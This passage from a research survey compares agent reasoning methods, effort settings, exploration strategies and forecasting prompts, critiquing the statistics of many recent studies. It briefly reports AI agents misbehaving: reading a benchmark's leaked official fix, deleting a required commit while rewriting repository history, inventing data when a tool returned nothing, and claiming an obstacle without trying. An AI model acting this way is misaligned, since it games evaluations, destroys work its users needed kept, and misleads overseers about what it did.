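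The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a single agent with a higher step limit. Simhadri found that failures on HotpotQA were mostly loops of repeated searches, along with facts that the model invented. It's unclear whether one run of 21 steps would have done better or worse than three runs of seven. The HotpotQA result shows that three runs beat one, but it doesn't show that voting beats a longer search.

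An agent could also adjust how many tokens and tool calls it uses. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, by Tengxiao Liu and colleagues (November 2025), proposes a method called BATS. As Simhadri describes it, BATS gives the agent a running record of its budget for both. An agent that knows it has two searches left can choose them more carefully than one that knows only the question, but the record doesn't show whether another search will find anything.

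### Reasoning effort in agents

With current models, the simplest way to get more thinking is to raise the effort setting. Kapoor and colleagues tested this as part of 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They ran three Claude models with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

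The 21 include ties, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Even if effort made no difference, about half of the 36 would come out lower by chance, so the result is better evidence that higher effort has no consistent benefit than that it does harm. The "high" setting was also modest by current standards. It limited the Claude models to 4,096 tokens, fewer than Althoubi's Qwen3 models averaged per problem.

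In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight newer models. The table shows the models' accuracy at the lowest and highest effort levels tested with reasoning on. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and the sample from SWE-Bench Pro has 44 changes to real software projects.

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
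|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7% | 49.4 → 70.8% | 47.7 → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 → 97.0% | 65.2 → 74.2% | 50.0 → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7% | 76.4 → 82.0% | 59.1 → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3% | 57.3 → 75.3% | 56.8 → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3 → 90.7% | 71.9 → 71.9% | 54.5 → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3% | 31.5 → 37.1% | 25.0 → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7% | 77.5 → 73.0% | 54.5 → 70.5% |
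| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 → 95.3% | 56.2 → 69.7% | 54.5 → 72.7% |

More effort helped seven of the eight models on AIME, six on Terminal-Bench and five on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent results are noisy, since each task ran only once per setting and a score on 44 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points. Still, most of the changes are gains, some of them large.

Sun and colleagues put more emphasis on tasks that a model solved at one effort level and failed at a higher one. When GPT-5.6-sol went from its second-highest tested setting to its highest on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight. Such losses would occur even if effort had no effect. A task that an agent solves 80% of the time at both settings has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of succeeding in the lower run and failing in the higher one. On another set of coding tasks, with four runs per setting, the researchers report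 that reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. A user who gets only one run can still lose a task this way, but the losses don't show that extra thinking made any particular task harder.

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) found diminishing returns from raising Kimi K3's effort level. Across four agent benchmarks, going from low to high effort raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%, but going from high to maximum brought no measurable gain. Of the extra tokens used at maximum effort, 81% went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same and 12% to tasks that changed from failure to success.

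While Kimi K3 worked on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, a second model marked reasoning that repeated earlier text or added nothing. Deleting these passages before each action removed 41% of the reasoning and left success almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.0%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0%. On MCP-Atlas, where agents must choose among many unfamiliar tools, deleting the marked passages lowered success from 65.0% to 62.3%, and deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 56.0%. Removing only the marked passages therefore seems much safer than removing all the reasoning.

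### When more thinking means more action

Raising the effort setting can also increase the number of actions an agent takes. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the agent averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at the highest. The cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because each extra call had to process the growing history again. Zeng and colleagues also found that more effort meant more turns on SWE-bench Verified. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the number of turns hardly changed, and the agent mostly wrote more between them.

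Turning reasoning off can increase the number of actions too. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Kimi K3 did slightly better at low effort than with reasoning off, and used fewer tokens in total.

The extra actions may also explain an apparent benefit of thinking. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both effort levels. Its improvement in the original version seems to have come mostly from a new observation, the official fix, which was not supposed to be available.

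Higher effort also led agents to check their work more, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed, but these checks can miss important errors. When GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a software repository, its run at lower effort passed. Its run at maximum effort checked more but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the task required it to keep.

### Paying for effort only after a failure

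Since the best effort setting varies from task to task, Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose one from the task description. The models' choices did not consistently beat assigning effort at random. An alternative, called laddering, runs the agent at the lowest effort, checks the result and makes one new attempt at the highest effort if the first failed. With GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, laddering solved 88.6% of tasks, compared with 83.0% when always using the highest effort, and cost 17.4% less.

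The comparison favours laddering because it gets a second attempt and an external check to determine when to use it. By design, laddering keeps every success from either setting. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of attempts on the 113 coding tasks with repeated runs. In each pair, the second attempt ran only if the first had failed.

| Effort of the two attempts | GPT-5.6-sol, success | Cost per task | GPT-5.6-luna, success | Cost per task |
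|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 2.8% | $0.03 |
| Low, then highest | 76.8% | $3.80 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| Highest, then highest | 79.9% | $6.04 | 70.6% | $0.43 |

For the same number of attempts, starting at the highest effort solved the most tasks. With GPT-5.6-sol, retrying at high instead of low effort cost about $12 per additional success, and making the first attempt at high effort too cost about $73 per further success. With GPT-5.6-luna, the same changes cost about $0.51 and $0.87. GPT-5.6-luna almost never succeeded at low effort, so starting with a cheap low-effort attempt saved very little.

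## Whether the best method depends on the task and the model

The best effort setting varies from task to task, and the best method may too. If so, whether ReAct beats a plain chain of thought depends on the task and the model. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment supporting this view in *Select-then-Solve*. Each of four models attempted 761 tasks from ten benchmarks once with each of six methods, for about 18,000 runs in total.

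### Six methods on ten benchmarks

Answering directly and a chain of thought each take a single call to the model and have no tools. ReAct, which has up to 15 turns here, can search the web and run Python code, and so can three other methods:

- **Plan-Execute:** the model writes a full plan and then carries it out.
- **Reflection:** the model solves the task, criticises its answer and revises it, up to three times.
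- **ReCode:** the model writes a program with gaps in it, fills the gaps with more code and runs the result.

The table gives GPT-5's success rates on four of the benchmarks. SEAL contains questions about recent events, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Method | Tools | GAIA | SEAL | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
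| Direct | no | 28% | 16% | 88% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | no | 40% | 34% | 89% | 70% |
| ReAct | yes | 72% | 28% | 89% | 86% |
| Plan-Execute | yes | 68% | 48% | 83% | 35% |
| Reflection | yes | 58% | 46% | 85% | 85% |
| ReCode | yes | 38% | 10% | 84% | 95% |

No method was best in every case. ReAct had the highest average for GPT-5 and for both Qwen models, while Gemini 3 Flash did best with a chain of thought. A method could also help one model and hurt another. On HumanEval, a chain of thought lowered GPT-5's score by 15 points and raised Gemini's from 73% to 99%.

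### How much web search explains

The largest gain in the table, 44 points for GPT-5 with ReAct on GAIA, fits the view that information matters most. Many GAIA questions need the web. On MMLU, where GPT-5 can already answer most questions without tools, ReAct raised its score by one point. One GAIA question asks for the first name of the character played in *Magda M.* by the actor who played Ray in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*. Without tools, GPT-5 answered Andrzej in one run and Bartek in the other. With ReAct, it made seven tool calls, switched from English to Polish searches, and found the right name, Wojciech.

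But a chain of thought also raised GPT-5's scores, by 12 points on GAIA and 18 on SEAL, even though it brings in no outside facts. It raised the other three models' scores by 10 to 26 points on GAIA and 22 to 40 on SEAL. On SEAL, where web search ought to matter a great deal, ReAct tied with the chain of thought on Gemini, at 62%, and scored lower on the other three models.

Reasoning may have helped the models retrieve or derive answers from information learned in training. The scoring may also have contributed, because on these two benchmarks the program could accept an answer that shared enough words with the reference answer. This might favour longer answers over the short ones requested in the direct prompt.

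Access to the web does not guarantee a good result. With GPT-5 on SEAL, ReCode scored 10% and Plan-Execute scored 48%, although both had the same tools. One question was which country was the second-largest rice producer in 2023. The answer is China, but the model's first guess was India. ReAct corrected the guess after five tool calls. Reflection made ten tool calls, found conflicting evidence and still answered India.

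Zhou, Tan and colleagues count tools as part of a method, because people normally use ReAct with tools. That is reasonable for someone choosing between finished systems, but the 32-point gap between ReAct and chain of thought on GAIA therefore reflects both the reasoning procedure and the information that tools provide.

The direct baseline also includes reasoning, since GPT-5 reasons by default. Even a model with its thinking mode switched off may reason in its answer if the prompt leaves room for it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep thinking when told not to, therefore tests several levels of suppression. The strictest begins the model's reply with "The answer is", so the model has to complete the sentence.

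### Scores that may reflect formatting

Some scores are so low that poor reasoning probably doesn't explain them. Qwen3-Max scored 83% on MMLU when it answered directly but 10% with Reflection, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. Gemini scored 82% on MATH-500 directly but 12% with ReAct, even though it scored 88% on MMLU and 98% on HumanEval with ReAct.

A likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers. On maths problems it looks for a number in a particular format. Gemini's scores on MATH-500 also collapsed with Plan-Execute (25%) and Reflection (15%), which run in similar loops, but not with a chain of thought or ReCode. The paper's appendix gives the prompts and settings but doesn't explain the collapse. The researchers do mention correcting a similar format problem that had affected ReCode on HumanEval.

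Formatting could also distort their conclusion that structured methods help weak models most. Their clearest example is Qwen3-30B on HumanEval, which scored 18% when answering directly and 64% with a chain of thought. But the same model scored 96% with ReCode, so it could evidently write most of the programs. Some of its failures when answering directly probably came from how it formatted its code.

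### Luck and the choice of method

If methods suit different tasks, an agent should gain by choosing one for each task. To find the most it could gain, the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the five methods other than Direct had solved it. They call this perfect chooser an oracle, and report that it beat the best fixed method by 17.1 points on average. (The four gaps they list, one for each model, actually average 19.3.)

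An oracle of this kind also collects lucky runs. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of solving a task with any of the five methods. At least one of five independent attempts will succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If a model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark, never solves 30%, and solves the other 20% half the time, whatever the method, then every method scores 60% on average. The oracle still scores 50 + 20 × 0.969 = 69.4%, more than nine points higher, even though the methods don't differ.

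Zhou, Tan and colleagues argue that the gap is not noise because the methods solved different sets of tasks. Chain of thought and Reflection, the most similar pair, shared 61% of the tasks that either had solved. But two runs of the same method would also solve different sets, and unreadable answers would make the sets look even more different. The study lacks a control that runs one method five times and measures how far the best of its five answers beats a single run. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but the control is still needed because agents vary from run to run even then.

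They propose a router, a small program that reads a task and picks a method before the model starts. It is a better test than the oracle because it has to choose without seeing the results. They trained one router for each model on 532 tasks, counting the cheapest successful method as the correct choice, and tested each router on the other 229. The best type of router averaged 53.1% across the four models, compared with 50.3% for the best fixed method and 47.6% for answering directly.

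That gain of 2.8 points is about six tasks per model. Much of it seems to come from recognising the type of task. A simpler router, which used features such as the benchmark's name and whether the text contained code, averaged 52.1%. Real users' requests don't come with a benchmark name, but a router that used only the wording of the task did as well, at 52.9%.

Asking the models to choose the method themselves worked less well. The paper gives two scores for GPT-5 as its own router, 67.1% in the text and 60.3% in the full results. The lower figure equals its score when it always answers directly. Qwen3-Max's score fell from 49.8% to 42.4% after it picked ReAct for 42% of the tasks, including some that needed no search.

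In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck can affect the result when someone picks the best of many methods. Their system wrote and tested new procedures for small Qwen3 models on 30 benchmarks, without internet access. The chosen procedures beat the strongest standard method by 4.3 points on the questions used for the final selection. On fresh questions the lead was 0.7 points, although the procedures cost 39% less to run. When Lu and colleagues moved the work to GPT-5, two of the standard methods returned malformed answers, so some of the procedures' apparent advantage there came from formatting.

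### Taking the thoughts out of the loop

*Select-then-Solve* does not include an agent that uses tools without writing thoughts. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) had already tested one in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, using two ordinary models and two reasoning models. The table gives each model's success rate in the ReAct loop with and without thoughts.

| Model | Type | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
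|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | ordinary | 83.6 → 76.4% | 70.9 → 78.2% | 27.3 → 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 94.6 → 83.6% | 70.9 → 87.3% | 30.9 → 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 83.6 → 80.0% | 78.2 → 70.9% | 43.6 → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 89.1 → 94.6% | 76.4 → 89.1% | 30.9 → 43.6% |

Without thoughts, three of the four models did worse on household chores, and three of the four did better on shopping and on question answering. The researchers suggest that shopping mostly calls for quick, structured decisions, while chores require an agent to plan and keep track of its progress. The shopping result is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with PaLM in 2022.

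With 55 tasks per benchmark, however, each task is worth 1.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of nine tasks on WebShop is the only one of the twelve changes that is significant at the 5% level, and one such result in twelve could easily be luck. Removing the worked examples from the ALFWorld prompts had a far larger effect than removing the thoughts, lowering five models' scores by between 18 and 84 points.

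It also isn't clear what "without thoughts" means for a reasoning model. R1 reasons at length before it answers, so removing ReAct's thoughts from the format may have left most of its reasoning in place. *Think or Remember* (2026) treats visible thoughts and a model's built-in reasoning as separate channels. In one set of 106 requests to a model, the program had dropped all built-in reasoning from earlier turns, but 76 requests still contained visible thoughts. An act-only test of a current model would have to control both channels.

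Moghe and Chin's agents for visual puzzles provide clearer evidence that written thoughts help. Removing one agent's tool for writing thoughts cut the cost by 32% but lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The agents without the tool still did far better than a single chain of thought, which solved 30%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as running code to check a proposed solution.

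Other experiments suggest that the value of thoughts depends on the model's ability and the kind of action. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), agents question a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. ReAct improved both evidence gathering and diagnosis with GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, but worsened both with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that thinking first helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus perceive and plan in simulated physical environments, but lowered their success at navigation and precise alignment.

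Thinking can also keep an agent from getting information. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that did a calculation itself instead of running the code tool, and got it wrong. Another decided it couldn't access an online document, but never tried. Zhou, Tie and colleagues saw something similar with R1, which made up data when a tool returned no real result. In the ReAct loop, R1 made correct plans 94% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, but it handled calls to software services correctly only 16% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4o.

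### Checking claims against a table

Comparing chain of thought with ReAct is fairer when both have the same evidence. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a table and a claim, and asked whether the table supported the claim. The ReAct agent could also query the table with SQL, a database language. A query can select rows or calculate a sum, but it can't add facts missing from the table.

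The results below are from before the researchers tuned the instructions. The claims in SciTab come from computer science papers and are often ambiguous, while those in TabFact are about Wikipedia tables.

| Model | SciTab, chain of thought | SciTab, ReAct | TabFact, chain of thought | TabFact, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.3% | 61.3% | 77.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 61.5% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
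| Gemma3-12B | 54.3% | 49.2% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.2% | 52.9% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% | 55.0% | 79.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 64.1% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

Chain of thought scored higher than ReAct on SciTab with all six models. On TabFact, ReAct scored higher with the Qwen and GPT models but lower with both Gemma models. The Qwen and Gemma scores on TabFact come from 8,609 claims, so Qwen3-8B's gain of six points with ReAct and Gemma3-12B's loss of more than ten are far too large to be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence that the ranking depends on the task and the model, because it doesn't have the difference in information that complicates *Select-then-Solve*.

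Du and colleagues examined 50 SciTab claims, tested with tuned instructions, to see why the methods differed. ReAct did better on this sample, with 60% against 54% for Qwen3-8B and 78% against 70% for Qwen3-32B. On the full test with the same instructions it did worse, by 4.2 and 7.3 points, so the sample can help identify possible causes but can't establish which method is better. The 8B model got five claims right with a chain of thought and wrong with ReAct, each time because it sent the SQL tool badly formatted data, received an error and gave up. ReAct did better on claims with several parts because the agent could go back and check each one. When using a chain of thought, the 32B model also sometimes treated a lower error rate as a worse result.

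Changing the instructions for the ReAct loop could close much of its gap with chain of thought. After one form of tuning, Qwen3-32B used the tool on 35% of SciTab claims instead of 90%, and its ReAct score rose from 61.5% to 66.2%, about level with untuned chain of thought. Access to tools may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if the agent skips them when they aren't useful.

### One loop, different tools

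Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, also gave every method the same material, which consisted of collections of documents or programs totaling about 100,000 tokens or more. A model answering directly had everything in its context. The ReAct agent had to fetch passages with a search tool that finds text of similar meaning. Mini-swe-agent, another program that alternates between the model and its tools, could run commands and scripts on the files.

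| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: direct | ReAct | mini-swe-agent | Gemini 3.8 Flash: direct | ReAct | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find people who meet several conditions | 58% | 32% | 42% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Find memos that contradict the others | 44% | 6% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 64% |
| Trace a chain of computations | 94% | 82% | 88% | 28% | 26% | 32% |
| Match programs that do the same thing | 44% | 52% | 42% | 0% | 28% | 0% |

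With GPT-5.6-sol, ReAct did worse than direct answering on three tasks and better on the fourth. With Gemini, it did better on two, including the memo task, where it had hurt GPT-5.6-sol most. Pham and colleagues attribute the pattern to the search tool. Searching for similar text works well for finding programs that may match, but the agent can only show that a memo is wrong by combining facts from two others, and the tool often failed to return both.

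On the memo task, GPT-5.6-sol scored 6% in one loop and 100% in another. The second agent collected the facts into a table and wrote a script to check them all, at about a fifth of the first agent's cost. Both agents act, read the result and act again, so readers can learn little from a claim that "ReAct" suits or doesn't suit a task unless they know which tools the agent had.

### An experiment that would separate method from information

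A cleaner experiment would cross every method with the same supplied evidence. Let S(m, e) be the success rate of method m with evidence e, where E is a fixed set of relevant facts and ∅ means that the model gets only the question. The value of the evidence to a model that answers directly is

S(direct, E) − S(direct, ∅)

and the value of ReAct's procedure, with the evidence held fixed, is

S(ReAct, E) − S(direct, E)

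If the second difference changes when E becomes ∅, the method and the evidence interact. This would happen, for example, if written thoughts helped only when the model had new information to consider.

The experiment also needs a condition in which the agent finds its own evidence. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent picks a hotel with a free room 30% of the time when it answers directly and 80% of the time with ReAct. The experimenter then gives the direct model the booking pages that the ReAct agent opened, without the agent's thoughts. If the direct model now scores 78%, ReAct helped mainly by finding the pages. If it scores 45%, the written reasoning also helped the agent use them. A control condition should supply pages of the same length about hotels in another city, to test whether extra text alone changes the answer.

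Such an experiment would need far more tasks than most of the experiments above used. If each condition uses different tasks, an experimenter needs roughly 1,500 tasks per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference around a 60% success rate. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce that number, and repeated runs would show how much of each difference is noise.

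No published study appears to have tested every combination of reasoning method, task and model, though several have tested some of them. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that this kind of design is practical by testing all eight combinations of three tools on translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check, but it doesn't vary the reasoning. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) changes the documents that a ReAct agent receives but not its reasoning.

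Mouseli and Moayedi instead kept the history fixed and swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to work out from an announced change whether a file was currently locked. It moved the file 37 times when the file was unlocked and 4 times when it was locked. With reasoning swapped in from the other version of the history, the counts were 4 and 39.

In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 with a plain chain of thought (44.2%), with retrieved text placed in the prompt beforehand (42.4%), and with a search tool that the model could use while reasoning (50.6%). The third setup works like ReAct and scored highest, but there was no net gain on the problems where the model searched, since 25 answers improved and 25 got worse. The overall net gain of 32 problems must then have come from those where the model retrieved nothing, perhaps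 because the prompt that offered the tool also changed how the model reasoned. The two retrieval conditions also used different text, so comparing them can't show whether it's better to supply a given fact or let the model find it.

The closest test is *Astro2Method* (Fan, He and Nargesian, 2026), which measures scientific judgement. Each of its 500 questions describes a problem in astronomy and asks which of two machine-learning methods worked better, according to a paper from 2024 or later. The table covers the 124 hard questions, on which guessing would score 50%.

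| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.5% | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| ReAct, searching papers from before 2024 | 54.0% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| Agent required to search the web | 75.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| Direct answer, with details of the experiment supplied | 75.0% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

ReAct gave no clear benefit when it could search only older papers. Giving the direct model a description of how the experiment processed its data, with the names of the competing methods hidden, raised its score by 12 to 15 points, which was as good as or better than searching the web. The web agents gained almost entirely on questions where they found the paper the question came from. Across all 500 questions, finding that paper raised accuracy by 11 to 19 points over an agent free to choose its own approach, while searches that missed it changed accuracy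 by little more than a point either way.

These results tentatively suggest that the information a model receives matters more than its reasoning method. The supplied description comes from the paper that contains the answer, so it may include hints even with the names hidden. With 124 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about eight points. Fan and colleagues didn't run the ReAct agent with the same description in its prompt, so we don't know whether alternating reasoning and action would have improved on the 75% that GPT-5.6 Luna reached by answering immediately.

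## Choices under uncertainty and in games

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with a right answer or a goal that a program could check. Many decisions can't be checked this way when they are made. A chemist choosing the next experiment doesn't know which one will work, a forecaster has to wait for the event, and in a game the best move depends on what the other players do. When a choice involves sharing or taste, people may disagree about it even after they know the outcome.

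### Trying an unfamiliar option

Researchers often study exploration with the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing how much reward each one tends to give, and sees only the reward from the option it chose. It can exploit the option that has given the best rewards so far, or explore others that may be better. Its regret is the difference between the reward the best option would have given and the reward the agent received.

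Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave models five buttons and 100 presses. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the other four each did so 40% of the time. In the table, a run counts as stuck if the agent never pressed the best button in its last 50 presses. They ran GPT-4 ten times with each prompt.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Runs that got stuck |
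|---|---|
| List of past presses, no reasoning | 50% |
| List of past presses, one request to reason | 50% |
| Summary of past presses, no reasoning | 60% |
| List of past presses, hint to explore, no reasoning | 70% |
| Summary, hint to explore, one request to reason | 30% |
| Summary, hint to explore, repeated request to reason | 0% |

Only the last prompt worked well. GPT-4 often didn't reason when asked only once, so the prompt repeated the request at the end. The summary gave the number of presses and the average payout for each button, which saved GPT-4 from having to calculate them from the list.

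Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary was essential, but their longer test supports this only weakly. In runs of 200 presses, about one of 40 got stuck with the summary (3%) and about five of 40 with the list (12%), a difference that could be due to chance. The list also gave a higher median reward, 0.65 compared with 0.54, on a scale from 0 for always pressing a worse button to 1 for always pressing the best.

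An agent may also state the right rule for exploring and then break it. A standard rule, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent presses it. One common version is

U_a = m_a + √(2 ln t / n_a)

where m_a is the average payout of button a, n_a is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses a red button has averaged 0.6 over 12 presses and a blue one 0.5 over three. Their scores are 1.31 and 1.91, so the rule picks blue. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button at least once.

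Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 27B write out the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when its reasoning was right, the model mostly made the greedy choice, picking the best button it had already tried. The paper gives the share of greedy choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another, and the share of right choices as 21%. Similarly, Mouseli and Moayedi's agents moved files that an accurate table listed as locked.

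Written reasoning helped the Gemma models explore. With ten buttons and 50 presses, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons without reasoning. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. But the biggest improvement came from having the agent try every button once at the start, after which the 27B model nearly matched UCB. The model could evidently use observations, and its main weakness was in collecting them.

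Training also reduced the problem. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model to imitate UCB, it came close to UCB's results whether or not the training examples included reasoning. As in the ALFWorld experiments, a model could learn to choose well without first writing out its reasoning.

### What newer models do

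Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, varied how much o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned, and compared them with people who had played the same games. When there were two options with fixed average payouts, more reasoning led both models to choose at random less often and to seek out uncertain options more. With more reasoning, o3-mini sought out uncertain options even more than people did.

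The other game had four options whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that had been poor could become the best. More reasoning moved the models in the same direction, but they still sought out uncertain options much less than people did, and people had the lowest regret. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested a narrower skill, choosing the best action from a given history. It found that reasoning models did this better than other models, and that short summary statistics in the prompt helped.

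By August 2026, some fairly small models could match UCB on a simple bandit, as long as the options had neutral names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. It measured regret from 0 for perfect play to 1 for always choosing the worst option. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB.

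The researchers then named the options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". When the names were accurate, Qwen's regret fell to between 0 and 0.03, well below UCB's, because the model could go straight to the best option. When they swapped the names of the best and worst options, Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90. Gemini was harder to mislead, with regret of 0.17 to 0.27, but its regret reached 0.56 on a clothing task in which the names drew on general knowledge about what people wear.

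Relying on names is sensible when they are usually accurate, but an agent that keeps choosing "Highest" never sees the payouts that would show the name is false. A warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore usually lowered regret in these cases, though the size of the reduction varied widely across models and tasks. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences between conditions mean little.

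### Choosing the next experiment

Scientific work has many more options, and each try can be expensive. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of existing results from chemistry, biology and materials science. One task was to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. Each model could try 50 combinations in ten batches, and a program looked up the result of each.

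The researchers compared the models with statistical methods that predict the result of every untested candidate and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The models mostly proposed candidates that differed little from those already in their prompts. Only one comparison method stayed as close to past candidates, and it works by changing a single component of the best candidate so far. Turning reasoning on made the models stay even closer to past candidates.

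The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. But a stronger stated aim to explore was not associated with choosing newer or rarer candidates, and explicitly telling the models to explore changed nothing. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at finding informative candidates and call the cause "context-stickiness". They also found that the models changed their stated beliefs more after new results than the data justified, so too much faith in textbook chemistry doesn't explain the problem.

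To test the cause, the researchers removed past results from the prompts of agents that could use one of the statistical methods as a tool. The tool still learned from every result and could recommend candidates. With past results in the prompt, these agents explored more than models without the tool but less than the methods designed to explore. Without past results in the prompt, they explored about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each candidate with the probability that it is the best.

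This is good evidence that the list of past results reduced the agents' exploration. But some of the added variety may have come from the tool's recommendations, since an agent with no data of its own has little else to base its choices on. The effect on scores was mixed. Staying close to a good candidate works on some problems, and seven datasets were too few to establish when removing the history helps.

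No set-up beat the best statistical method on average, although the models beat it on two of the seven datasets. Including chemical names and descriptions helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, with a 95% interval from a slight harm to a gain of more than two and a half batches. Relevant, accurate information in a prompt can therefore narrow an agent's choices, and a designer may do better to pass past results through a statistical tool than to list them all.

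### Forecasting with different prompts

A forecast is a probability, and nobody can score it until the event has happened or failed to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error over N questions:

B = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the forecast, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

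A majority vote on what will happen suits this task badly. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30, where lower is better. Asking a model 21 times for a yes or no and reporting only the majority answer would discard the model's uncertainty, which averaging its probabilities preserves.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 changes to a plain prompt on four non-reasoning models. The models answered 100 questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended, and couldn't look anything up. Their average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, a little better than always saying 50%.

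Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the Brier score by 0.011, about 5%. This wasn't statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from almost no change to an improvement of about 0.022, so a modest benefit is quite possible. A prompt labelled "Self-Consistency" worsened the score by 0.009, also not significantly. This prompt produced only one response, at temperature 0, so it doesn't test voting over several samples.

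Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a prior probability and revising it with each piece of evidence. It raised the score by 0.030, where a higher score is worse. The other asked the model to propose, evaluate and select answers, and raised the score by 0.033. These prompts also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 17 to 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. More elaborate reasoning may have increased the models' confidence without giving them better information.

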